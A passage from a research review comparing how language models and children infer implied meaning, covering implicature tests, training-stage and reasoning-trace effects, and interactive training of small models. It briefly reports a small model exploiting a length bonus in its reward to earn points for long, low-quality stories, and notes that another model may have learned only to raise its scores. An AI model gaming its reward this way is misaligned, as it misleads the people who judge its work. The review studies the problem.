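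The same model can even produce the scores of different ages. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks. The older the child a model played, the more often it answered correctly and the more complex its language became. The models themselves did not change between ages, and presumably drew on what people write about children.

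Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe Kosinski's argument that researchers must either accept that models which pass theory-of-mind tests have a theory of mind, or reconsider the tests they use on people. Tomer Ullman replies that one can trust a test for people and still doubt that a model which passes it has a theory of mind. That seems right, because a model's training data may include thousands of discussions of the Sally-Anne test, which children are unlikely to have read before they take it.

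Two learners can also reach the same result in different ways. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) compares four children, followed from the age of 18 months to a little over three years, with 15 versions of the small model Pythia-70m saved at different points in its training. The children and the model both ended up using "a" and "the" about equally often, but the children began by leaving the words out or favouring "a", while the model began by using only "the".

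However, the earliest version of the model that La Fiandra and colleagues examined mostly repeated "and" and "the", two of the most common words in English, and never used "the" properly, so its first stage wasn't much like learning to use the word. The children were also talking for their own reasons, while the model was continuing lines spoken by a parent. The study shows that a model and children can reach similar final scores after starting differently, but it doesn't establish how models in general learn these words.

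To find out, researchers would need to repeat the training. *Language acquisition* (2023) describes a grammar study that trained 48 copies of a GPT-2 model, each starting from different random settings. The researchers tested every copy after each 100 steps of training to compare the models' progress with that of 54 children aged 18 months to six years. The copies learned the rules in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.74. If each had learned in a different order, there would have been no typical model to compare with children.

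A matched study of pragmatics could use the same method with new questions about vague answers, hints and the word "some". Researchers would test children at several ages, perhaps three, five and seven, and several versions of each model saved during training. They could then compare the order in which children and models master the inferences, even if their scores never match.

The responses would have to be equivalent too. If children point to one of two answers, a model should choose between the same two, with the order reversed half the time. If a model is scored on the answer it is likely to produce, the researchers should also record what children say when asked the question. Both groups would need control questions to show that they understood the task. Changes such as mentioning "all" before testing "some" would show whether the same help works for both.

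The first saved version of the model would also have to come early enough in training. La Fiandra and colleagues first measured Pythia-70m after about 270 million tokens of training, more than four times Frank's upper estimate of the number of words a child hears by the age of five.

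## Experiments that vary model size, training stage or thinking time

To find out what makes a language model better at inferring implied meaning, researchers have to hold as much as possible constant and change one thing, such as the number of parameters, the stage of training or how much the model reasons before answering.

### Yes or no

In an influential early study, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. For example, Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan answers, "I have to work." For most models, an item counted as correct if the model gave the right ending, here "which means no", a higher probability than the wrong one, "which means yes". People averaged 86%, and guessing would give 50%.

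Without any worked examples in the prompt, base models scored between 51% and 61%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 58%. A model tuned on dialogue did no better, and neither did Flan-T5 or T0, whose developers wrote one instruction for each dataset and reused it for every example. The models that did better were trained on a separate instruction for each example. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 72%, and GPT-4, which the researchers added later, scored 82%.

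Ruis and colleagues concluded that varied instructions matter, but OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models, and those models could have shared other advantages. The best comparison was between Cohere's two 52-billion-parameter models, a base model and a tuned version of it. Tuning made little difference without worked examples, when the two scored 59% and 60%, but with five examples the base model scored 65% and the tuned one 75%. The examples probably helped by showing the format, since the tuned model did just as well when they had random answers.

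Accuracy also rose with size in one series of tuned OpenAI models, from 57% for the smallest to 72% for the largest. No other family improved significantly with size unless the prompt included examples. Ruis and colleagues extended a straight line through the scores of GPT-3's two largest versions and estimated that the model would need 642 billion parameters to match people.

Later tests of newer base models changed that estimate. Yu and colleagues found that OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, scored 72% with only 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion. Text prediction can therefore produce much more of this ability than GPT-3's score suggested. However, the improvement may not come from ordinary text alone. The test exchanges had been public for several years, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Developers of recent base models also sometimes include instructions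 in the training text, as Olmo 3's developers did.

### Explaining a choice of words

A yes-or-no question reveals little of what a model understands about a speaker. Yu and colleagues therefore built a dataset called ALTPRAG around the alternatives a speaker could have chosen. In one item, someone leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could reply, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by the first reply and why someone might prefer it to the second.

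GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. They doubled the total to 1,300 by swapping the two replies in each item. The researchers tested 22 models. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations by scoring them out of ten and by choosing the better of two.

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about six out of ten, while preference-tuned models generally scored eight or more. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the explanation from the later stage of training.

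| Model | Instruction-tuned over base | Preference-tuned over instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3 tuning, 8 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3 tuning, 70 billion | 61% | 90% |

The exception is the largest OLMo-2 model, whose base version beat its instruction-tuned version 57% to 43%. Yu and colleagues don't explain this. They gave every model a prompt designed to get good answers from base models, which may have especially suited a strong base model. But the other large model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, improved with instruction tuning, so size alone doesn't explain the exception.

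Larger models also gave better explanations. GPT-4.1 chose the 70-billion-parameter Llama's explanations over the smaller Llama's 66% of the time, although both models were trained on the same text. More training text may also help. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.5, slightly above the 6.1 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, after training on nine times as many tokens. But the two models were trained on different text, so its quality could matter as much as its quantity.

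A bigger concern is that OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The judge may have favoured explanations written in the same fluent, orderly style as the reference, which tuning teaches models to use. A base model might understand the joke about Fridays but explain it clumsily.

To check GPT-4.1's judgments, two trained annotators scored 150 explanations and compared 150 pairs. Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the stage of training, and they usually preferred the same explanation as GPT-4.1. The results are therefore unlikely to come only from one company's models favouring each other. But people can also be swayed by good writing, and the annotators could not independently know why an invented speaker chose a reply.

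The gains also come from fewer kinds of training than they appear to. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) tuned all these models, and for the OLMo-2 and Llama models it used Tülu 3, its published collection of instructions and preferences. The table is therefore good evidence that AI2's methods improve explanations of intent, but weaker evidence about instruction and preference tuning in general.

### More thinking, fewer implicatures

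Ruis and colleagues also asked models to reason before answering, which raised GPT-4's score from 82% to 86.5%, about the human average. Without this step, GPT-4 had misunderstood the reply "You can't rely on it" to the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" After reasoning that the bus existed but might be late, it usually gave the right answer, yes. Reasoning didn't help every model, and text-davinci-001's score fell by seven points.

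*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of reasoning much more thoroughly. Many recent models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the researchers could vary the amount of thinking without changing the model's parameters. Any difference in the answers must then come from the trace or the setting that controls it.

In a typical item, a speaker says, "Some boys play", and the model has to answer whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" counts as the pragmatic reading and "no" as the literal one. For "or", the pragmatic reading is "not both". The table below shows how answers changed when models did more thinking. The last column uses indirect answers from Ruis and colleagues' test, in which each item has a correct interpretation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

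| Model | Pragmatic readings of "some" | Pragmatic readings of "or" | Correct readings of indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 points* | −36.4* | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3* | −46.5* | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0* | −57.6* | +26.0* |
| GPT-5 | −20.6* | −18.8* | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9* | +4.4 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2* | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, and the change held up in the researchers' checks on the format. Four became less literal, one became more literal in only one format, and five didn't change significantly. Many of the individual figures are imprecise because the main tests had only 26 to 33 items per word. But with 300 items per word, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings of both "some" and "or" fell by 37.7 points.

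More thinking often helped with inferences that depend on the situation, so it didn't make models literal about everything. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers, where none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse. It also gained 10.7 points on figurative language.

A literal reading of "some" isn't necessarily a mistake, because "Some boys play" can mean "some but not all" or "some and possibly all", and a cautious listener may not want to guess what the speaker believes. When Kou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the cancellation test by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, thinking reduced the share of "not all" implicatures it recognised from 100% to 65%. But the share of cancellations it recognised, where the speaker takes back the "not all", rose from 46% to 94%.

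### When the wording of the question matters

Some models seemed to become more pragmatic only because thinking made them more likely to say yes. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" more often even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, Sonnet became more literal. Magistral-Small, one of the four open models that had shifted in the opposite direction, changed even more sharply on the reworded question, with its pragmatic readings falling by 53 points.

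The researchers also tried a version with three choices, in which the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false. Granite-3.3 had become 13 points more pragmatic about "some" in the yes-or-no version, but became 23 points more literal in this one. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B also reversed direction. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 became 56 points more literal in the yes-or-no version and didn't change with three choices. Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 only with yes-or-no questions, so its rise could be real or reflect a tendency to answer yes.

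Even Qwen3-8B, the paper's main example, was inconsistent. When "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised its rate of pragmatic answers by 23 points, from near zero. With three choices, it became more literal again with thinking, as did 21 of 24 models on at least one of the two words. The form of the three-choice question weakens this evidence. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the logically correct answer is "not necessarily", so a model that thinks harder should give it more often.

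Some items are also odd tests of what a speaker means. In one, the speaker says, "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model is asked whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Answering yes counts as a pragmatic reading, because "some" implies "not all", but many people would sensibly say no. Averaging over such different items can also hide opposite effects. For Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic readings by 60 points when both sentences contained a negation and raised it by 56 when only the first did.

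These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't seem to account for all of it. GPT-5 became more literal in both versions even though thinking made it more inclined to say yes, which should have made it less literal in the yes-or-no version. Most of the open models tested with three choices also changed in the same direction in both versions.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether models consider what the speaker knows, as Laura's listeners did with her unopened letters. In their scenarios, a speaker says "some" after checking either everything or only part of it. A panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in every scenario where the speaker had checked everything and knew that "all" was true, and acceptable in every scenario where the speaker had checked only part. Most models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of scenario. Even with thinking, Qwen3-32B's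 answers differed by only four points. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model distinguished them by 84 points at low effort but only 62.5 at high effort. For most of these models, neither the "not all" reading they start with nor the literal reading they end with seems to depend much on what the speaker knows.

### Cutting a trace short

To see when a model's answer changes, Kou and colleagues let it write a full reasoning trace, then cut the trace off at several points and made the model answer immediately from each one. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens and fell to 1% by the end. In two-thirds of the traces, the model gave the pragmatic answer at some early cut and the literal answer at the end.

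The paper's title describes this pattern as entertaining an implicature and then cancelling it. The order is consistent with the theory that listeners infer "not all" by default, and it fits poorly with the theory that the inference takes extra effort. But not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B became steadily more literal from the start, and Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed about the same. The two-thirds figure is also generous, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough to count.

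An answer forced halfway through a trace also may not reveal what the model had concluded by then. In an example from Kou and colleagues, the model must judge whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It writes that all elephants are mammals and that the sentence may not be the most precise. The trace breaks off just after "But wait, maybe the answer is No", and the model then answers yes.

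The example also shows that a model's literal answer can differ from a child's. Young children may accept the sentence because they don't think of "all", but this model accepted it after writing "all" in its trace. Qwen3-8B accepted such sentences about 97% of the time even without thinking, so longer reasoning had little room to make its answers more literal.

If the content of the trace matters, changing how it begins should change the answer. Kou and colleagues started the trace with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. This raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B took "some" to mean "not all" from 1% with ordinary thinking to 45%, slightly more than without thinking. A neutral sentence of the same length raised it to only 12%. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from zero to 13%. So at least some models can still make the inference after long reasoning,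 and whether they do depends partly on what they reason about.

Kou and colleagues also tried keeping the answer from the first 128 tokens for questions about what a speaker believed about "some" or "or". On one set of these questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1% to 20.5%. Most answers were still literal, and the method works only if a program can recognise these questions in advance.

### Where the literal reading begins

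Models differ in how they read "some" even before they think, so the amount of thinking isn't the only influence. Kou and colleagues compared saved versions of several models from different stages of training. They gave each version the same four-example prompt and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, with no reasoning trace before the answer. The indirect answers in the last column again come from Ruis and colleagues.

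| Model and stage of training | "Some" read as "not all" | Indirect answers read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Tuned on reasoning traces | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| Then preference tuning | 53.8% | 75.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 32.1% | 74.7% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on mathematics straight from the base | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| Olmo 3, the same on mixed tasks | 94.9% | 68.8% |
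| Tülu 3, instruction-tuned | 46.2% | 76.5% |
| Then preference tuning | 14.1% | 73.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% | 73.7% |

In Olmo 3, pragmatic readings of "some" dropped most when the developers tuned the base model on reasoning traces, and in Tülu 3 they dropped most during preference tuning. Before the main runs, Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would cause the drop, but the results don't support that as a general explanation. Reinforcement learning didn't change Tülu 3's readings. When applied directly to Olmo 3's base model, it either left the readings almost unchanged or made them more pragmatic.

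No training stage had the same effect on every model. Preference tuning made Tülu 3 more literal but made Olmo 3 more pragmatic again. Tuning on reasoning traces lowered Olmo 3's figure, while a Qwen model tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 went from 41% to 86%. The contents of the training data probably matter more than the name of the stage.

How much thinking can change a model's reading of "some" also depends on how the model reads it without thinking. After preference tuning, thinking lowered Olmo 3's rate of pragmatic readings by another 32 points. At the end of reinforcement learning, it lowered the rate by less than three points. A small effect of thinking may therefore mean only that the model already read "some" literally without it.

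### Better explanations, more literal answers

Yu and colleagues found that preference tuning improved explanations of intent from the 8-billion-parameter Llama with Tülu 3 tuning. GPT-4.1 preferred the preference-tuned version's explanations to the other version's 68% of the time. Kou and colleagues tested the same two versions and found that the preference-tuned one read "some" more literally, taking it to mean "not all" much less often.

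These results are compatible because the tests set different tasks. Yu and colleagues tell the model to look for the speaker's intention, so a literal paraphrase wouldn't answer the question. When Juan answers a party invitation with "I have to work", the words alone don't settle whether he is coming, and a model has to use what it knows about parties and jobs. But the literal meaning of "Some boys play" already provides a defensible answer. Tuning could make a model both better at explaining what speakers mean and more careful about drawing conclusions that don't strictly follow.

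Olmo 3 changed in this way when its developers tuned it on reasoning traces. It interpreted "some" much more literally, but its accuracy on indirect answers rose by ten points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't have this effect when it started from the base model, so the mathematics in Olmo 3's training may not be the cause, even though "some" in a mathematical problem normally means "at least one". Learning to imitate written reasoning might be more important, but none of these explanations fits every model. The Qwen model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, for example, became more pragmatic.

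Comparing saved versions of a model can show when an answer changed but can't isolate the cause, because a stage of tuning changes the training data, the learning method and the kind of reply the model usually gives. Olmo 3's reasoning version normally writes a trace before answering, so an answer without one may reflect an unfamiliar situation as well as a changed reading. With 26 to 33 items per word, a single item shifts the score by three or four points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The 36-point drop in Olmo 3 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from one training run.

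A stronger experiment would tune copies of the same base model on data that differed in only one respect, such as whether the traces included formal logic, and repeat each run. It would also need to test each model with and without a prompt to consider the speaker's intention. Otherwise, a model that had only changed its default interpretation would seem to have lost the ability to infer intent.

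### Asking when the intention isn't clear

A listener who can't work out what someone means can ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and models do this. The study used 300 conversations, 100 each from emotional support, language teaching and an exercise in persuading people to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message.

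The researchers counted three ways of building a shared understanding: questions that clarify what someone meant, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these. In the support conversations, people asked clarifying questions in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. These models are old, but the researchers also tried to find out which part of training caused the difference.

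The researchers trained Mistral 7B themselves, saving ten versions during instruction tuning and ten during preference tuning. For each version, they measured whether it clarified, followed up or acknowledged at the same points as the human supporters. Agreement with the supporters showed no trend during instruction tuning. During preference tuning, it fell for all three kinds of message as training went on (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89).

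The model still asked questions after preference tuning. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages in the instruction-tuned version to 16% in the preference-tuned version, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions also rose, from about 0.5% to 0.9%, though both figures are too small to support much of a conclusion. This model's clearest decline was in the timing of these messages. In a separate set of Llama models, the three kinds of message together became 7% less frequent after preference tuning with one method and 12% less frequent with another, and agreement with people also fell.

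The preference data are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the collection used to tune Mistral, 18% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues point out that such data reward a good response to a single message. Raters may reasonably prefer an answer over a question because they don't see the better answer that the question might have led to.

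Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5, given a prompt that encouraged all three kinds of message, asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11% and above the human supporters' 28%. It also began to ask a few clarifying questions, but their timing agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict.

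## Attempts to train language models through interaction

Children may learn partly from whether other people understand them. A toddler who asks for "that" and gets the wrong toy has to try again. A language model that received the same signal might learn some of the same things, perhaps from less text.

### A reward for being understood

Xu, Ralston and colleagues, in *Wanting to be Understood*, built a training loop that resembles a conversation between a parent and a toddler. The child's part went to a tiny model with 2.9 million parameters, which they had first trained on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to babies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the parent. Each conversation had an invented setting, such as a baby exploring a bin of fabric squares and plastic spoons, and lasted 25 turns. Each turn went like this:

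1. Gemini, under instructions to talk like an average parent, produces a remark.
2. The small model produces a reply.
3. Gemini receives separate instructions to act as a teacher watching the conversation, and scores how understandable the reply is from 0 to 100. (Xu and colleagues chose a teacher to avoid inflated scores.)
4. The score becomes the reward. After every five replies, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the small model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far each adjustment can go.
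5. Gemini answers the reply as the parent, and the conversation continues.

The scores rose by roughly 12 points over about 4,000 rounds, though they varied a lot from round to round. The model's replies also became more like those of real children, but its grammar didn't improve. On 11 items that called for the right form of an invented word, as in "two wugs", it got five right before the conversations and four afterwards.

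Xu and colleagues suggest that interaction may matter more for pragmatics than for the structure of language. But they measured the improvement with the same Gemini scores they had used as the reward, so the model may only have learned to get better scores. The scoring instructions also favour plain speech. A reply gets a low score if it "requires additional effort to understand the context and intention" behind a request, so "He has no hat on!" would score poorly as a way to ask for a hat. The reward trains the model to avoid hints and gives it no practice in interpreting other speakers' hints.

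A listener can also demonstrate understanding instead of rating it. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Lennart Stöpler and colleagues in which one model summarizes a passage and another has to answer a question using only the summary. The first model gets a reward if the answer is right. Here too, the model being trained is the speaker. The listener's parameters stay fixed, so the two models can't gradually develop a private code. The trained model's role is close to that of the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model, who chooses words for their effect on a listener. The training changed how the speaker wrote but didn't improve its results on standard language tests.

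### Predicting when a parent will say "Huh?"

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi derived a reward from how caregivers respond to children. They trained one model to predict whether a caregiver would respond to a child's sentence with a clarification request, such as "Huh?" They then used its predictions to tune a language model that had learned from speech to children, discouraging sentences likely to prompt such requests. The tuned model produced more grammatical sentences than before, but it did no better on difficult grammar tests.

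Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used the same method to compare several kinds of caregiver reaction. They trained small models on caregivers' speech from CHILDES, a public archive of family conversations, and then tuned copies of them with different rewards. Each reward came from a model that predicted one feature of the caregiver's response from a child's sentence. The table gives the estimated change in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, according to an automatic classifier. The columns show the number of words the models were trained on before tuning.

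| What earned the reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver would reuse the child's sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 |
| The caregiver would not ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| The caregiver would acknowledge the sentence, as with "okay" | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| The caregiver would respond warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| The caregiver's response would be close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

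The last row looks odd, because a parent who stays on the child's topic has presumably understood. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents also stay close to a child's meaning when they correct a mistake. If a child says "He falled" and a parent answers "Yes, he fell", the similarity between the two counts in favour of "He falled". A child would at least hear the right form, but the model received only a number, which encouraged the mistake without showing the correction.

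This training loop also has no listener. The reward model scores a sentence without the conversation around it, so a language model can learn from it that "Need some milk" tends to cause confusion, but not that the same sentence may be clear at breakfast and puzzling in the bath.

None of these rewards reliably improved scores on the standard grammar tests, in which a model should find "The dogs in the park are jumping" more probable than "The dog in the park are jumping". A reward that directly penalized grammatical errors did raise the scores, so the method can work in principle. The tests may also miss some of what the models learned. Fourtassi points out that at least 40% of young children's errors involve leaving out something the grammar requires, and these tests don't measure such omissions.

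### Learning from family dialogue

Padovani and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on both sides of conversations between children and caregivers. The training data was 10 million words from CHILDES, divided into groups of three consecutive turns so that sentences kept some of their context. They then tested whether, after a caregiver's remark, the model gave a higher probability to the child's actual reply than to a random reply from elsewhere in CHILDES. The two replies had the same number of words, and the researchers left out cases where the child repeated the caregiver.

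They also tuned copies of the model with DPO and PPO. With DPO, the model learned from 18,000 pairs like those in the test, or from pairs in which a Llama model had written the better reply while playing a child. With PPO, the model wrote its own replies, and each was rewarded for its similarity to Llama's reply in wording, its similarity in meaning, a rating from an OLMo model, or a measure of the probability Llama assigned to it.

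| Model | Real reply preferred |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 64.3% |
| DPO on natural dialogue | 68.4% |
| DPO on replies written by Llama | 64.9% |
| PPO, similar wording to Llama's reply | 62.0% |
| PPO, similar meaning to Llama's reply | 61.1% |
| PPO, rating by OLMo | 60.6% |
| PPO, probability according to Llama | 63.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested on 8,000 held-out pairs, so the four-point gain from natural dialogue is too large to be explained by the choice of items. The 0.6-point gain from Llama's replies could easily be chance. But the natural pairs also gave practice for the test, because the researchers took them from the same archive as the test pairs and built them in the same way.

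The PPO results are weaker evidence that rewards don't work, because training was unstable and the researchers didn't search for good settings. When OLMo supplied the rating, the reward began to fall partway through training, so they tested an earlier version of the model. Two of the rewards also compared the model's reply with a single reply from Llama. A child could sensibly answer most remarks in many ways, so a good answer could receive a low reward because it differed from Llama's.

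The test also barely measures whether a model understands intent. A random reply is usually about something else, so a model can often reject it by noticing the change of topic. To test whether a model understood "Can you shut the door?", researchers would need a wrong answer that fits the topic but misses the request, such as "Yes, I'm strong enough."

Still, the test measures something that grammar tests don't. Padovani and colleagues compared their family-dialogue model with one that the organisers of the BabyLM challenge had trained on a wider range of text, with corrections from a teacher model. The organisers' model scored 72% on one grammar test, compared with 56% for the family-dialogue model. On the dialogue pairs, it scored only 58%, lower than the family-dialogue model had scored even before tuning.

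### The BabyLM interaction track

For a new part of the BabyLM challenge, *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) invited researchers to train a small model with help from a larger "teacher" model. The small model could learn from at most 100 million words, including any the teacher wrote, and could generate at most 100 million itself. It could learn from the teacher's text but not from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible words. In the organisers' example, a small model completed passages, a Llama model corrected the completions for grammar, coherence and relevance, and the small model learned to prefer the corrections. Parents rarely edit a toddler's sentences like this, so the rules allowed much more explicit teaching than most children get.

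In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for how well it continued the opening of a fairy tale. A Llama model gave each story up to three points apiece for readability, coherence and creativity. A model first trained on 90 million words and then rewarded in this way wrote higher-scoring stories than one trained on 500 million words without rewards. The researchers conclude that 1 million words of interaction can improve storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary text.

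That comparison is generous to interaction. The million words are only those the model read, and it also wrote 331,200 stories during the training. The Llama model that scored the final stories had supplied the rewards too. The reward also included a bonus for length:

$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left(\frac{\text{teacher's points}}{9} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}\right)$$

The full formula also discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. A story that the teacher scored zero could still get a reward of 0.29 out of 1 if it was as long as possible. The model with the least earlier training, on 20 million words, seems to have learned this. Its stories became much longer, but the teacher kept scoring them close to zero.

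Conversation is harder than storytelling because each reply has to fit what someone else has just said. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked an earlier BabyLM what it liked to do in summer. It repeated the question and added that winter was about to begin. They had a larger model rewrite the replies of their own BabyLM, then tuned that BabyLM to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent, but it still had difficulty responding directly and meaningfully over several turns.

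*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, February 2026) announced that the challenge would no longer have a separate interaction track, because too few researchers had entered it and none of the entries had outperformed the models in the main track, which learned from text alone. Researchers can still use a teacher model, but they now compete with everyone else.

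*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) sounds more positive, reporting that some interaction entries outperformed earlier methods. Both accounts can be right, because an entry can beat previous methods and still lose to that year's best text-only model. The organisers' statement is good evidence that the interactive methods tried in 2025 weren't an easy way to get high scores on the challenge's tests. Because there were so few entries, it is much weaker evidence about what interaction could achieve.

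BabyLM scores are weak evidence of whether a model can read intent. Bazin and colleagues describe BabyLM as a competition on tests of syntax. The 2025 tests also covered some knowledge of the world, how well models predict people's reading times, and whether a model can keep track of objects in a text. After storytelling, Mayer Martins and colleagues' best-trained model improved from 30.3% to 33.1% on the object-tracking test and hardly changed on most of the others. Even a child who became much better at understanding hints might not score higher on these tests.

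Researchers could test pragmatics more directly with the exchanges that Askari and colleagues adapted for BabyLMs. They would check whether a model is more likely to prefer "The lions" to "Some animals" as an answer about the zoo after interactive training than before. They would also need to train a copy of the model on the same amount of extra text without feedback, because the extra text alone might explain an improvement.

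### Training larger models to ask

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly rewarded a model for what it said. But an assistant has to work out what someone else wants, and sometimes the best way to do that is to ask.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for Friday and is equally likely to mean this Friday or the one after. If a correct booking scores 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing scores 0.5 on average. Asking first scores 0.8 if the reward deducts 0.2 for taking up the user's time. But if the earlier conversation makes one of the dates 90% likely, guessing scores 0.9 and is better than asking. Someone who rated only the first reply would see a question and no booking in either case. To learn when asking is worthwhile, the model has to continue the conversation until the booking succeeds or fails.

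*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, 2026) trains models on invented dialogues in which they have to ask clarifying questions to complete a task, with a reward that balances asking against acting. Task completion rose by 20.14 percentage points compared with the original models, and the trained models outperformed much larger commercial ones. The conversations didn't get longer, which suggests that the models weren't asking about everything.

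This is the most direct evidence here that interaction can help a model find out what someone wants, but asking for a missing detail is different from inferring it. A model can learn that restaurant bookings need a date without getting better at understanding "It's getting cold in here." The dialogues were also designed to make questions useful, whereas real users often give instructions that are incomplete but clear. Shaikh and colleagues' comparison would be a helpful check because it measures whether a model asks questions where people do.

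In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) train models in simulated lessons to ask for feedback and learn from it during the conversation. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on how people learn to learn from others. If a model learned to do this generally, it could use a correction about one task to interpret the next, as a child does after hearing "No, the other one."

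### A simulated user and a parent

Simulated users make this training practical, since a language model can take part in thousands of conversations. But it may not talk as people do. In Padovani and colleagues' experiment, the model learned very little from Llama's imitations of children about which replies real children give. Padovani and colleagues take this as a sign that language models still have trouble producing authentic interaction. Simulated users could have a similar weakness. If a simulated user states its needs more fully than a person would, a model that trains with it will get little practice at working out what people leave unsaid.

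Parents also adapt as their child develops. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* reports that caregivers' feedback on questions and answers varies in frequency and complexity over time, much like a curriculum made for that child. Xu and colleagues imitated this crudely by telling Gemini that the child was getting older, from 12 months at the start of training to 36 at the end. Salhan and colleagues tried a teacher that adjusted its language to the BabyLM's level and found only limited additional gains. Perhaps adaptation matters less than psychologists suppose, or adjusting word difficulty captures only a small part of what parents do.

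Parents also show whether they have understood a child through their faces, gestures and tone of voice, which the models in these experiments did not receive. When a parent looks puzzled at the wrong toy, the child can see where the misunderstanding lies, whereas a model given a low score has to find out by trial and error whether the problem was the grammar, the choice of word or the whole idea.

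The largest difference may be that children have their own goals. As Xu and colleagues note, a child who asks for water wants the water, and being understood is only a step towards getting it. Sometimes the parent understands and still says no, as some of the parents in New York did. When training rewards a model for completing the user's task, understanding a request and granting it nearly always go together, so the model has little opportunity to learn the difference.

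## Experiments in which misreading an instruction pays

In an ordinary comprehension test, the listener has no reason to misunderstand the speaker, so researchers usually count a literal response as a mistake. It may not be one when the listener and the speaker want different things, as with the child who put down the tablet and went on watching. Psychologists and computer scientists have deliberately set up such conflicts to test whether a listener can recover an intention and still act against it.

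### One instruction, three responses

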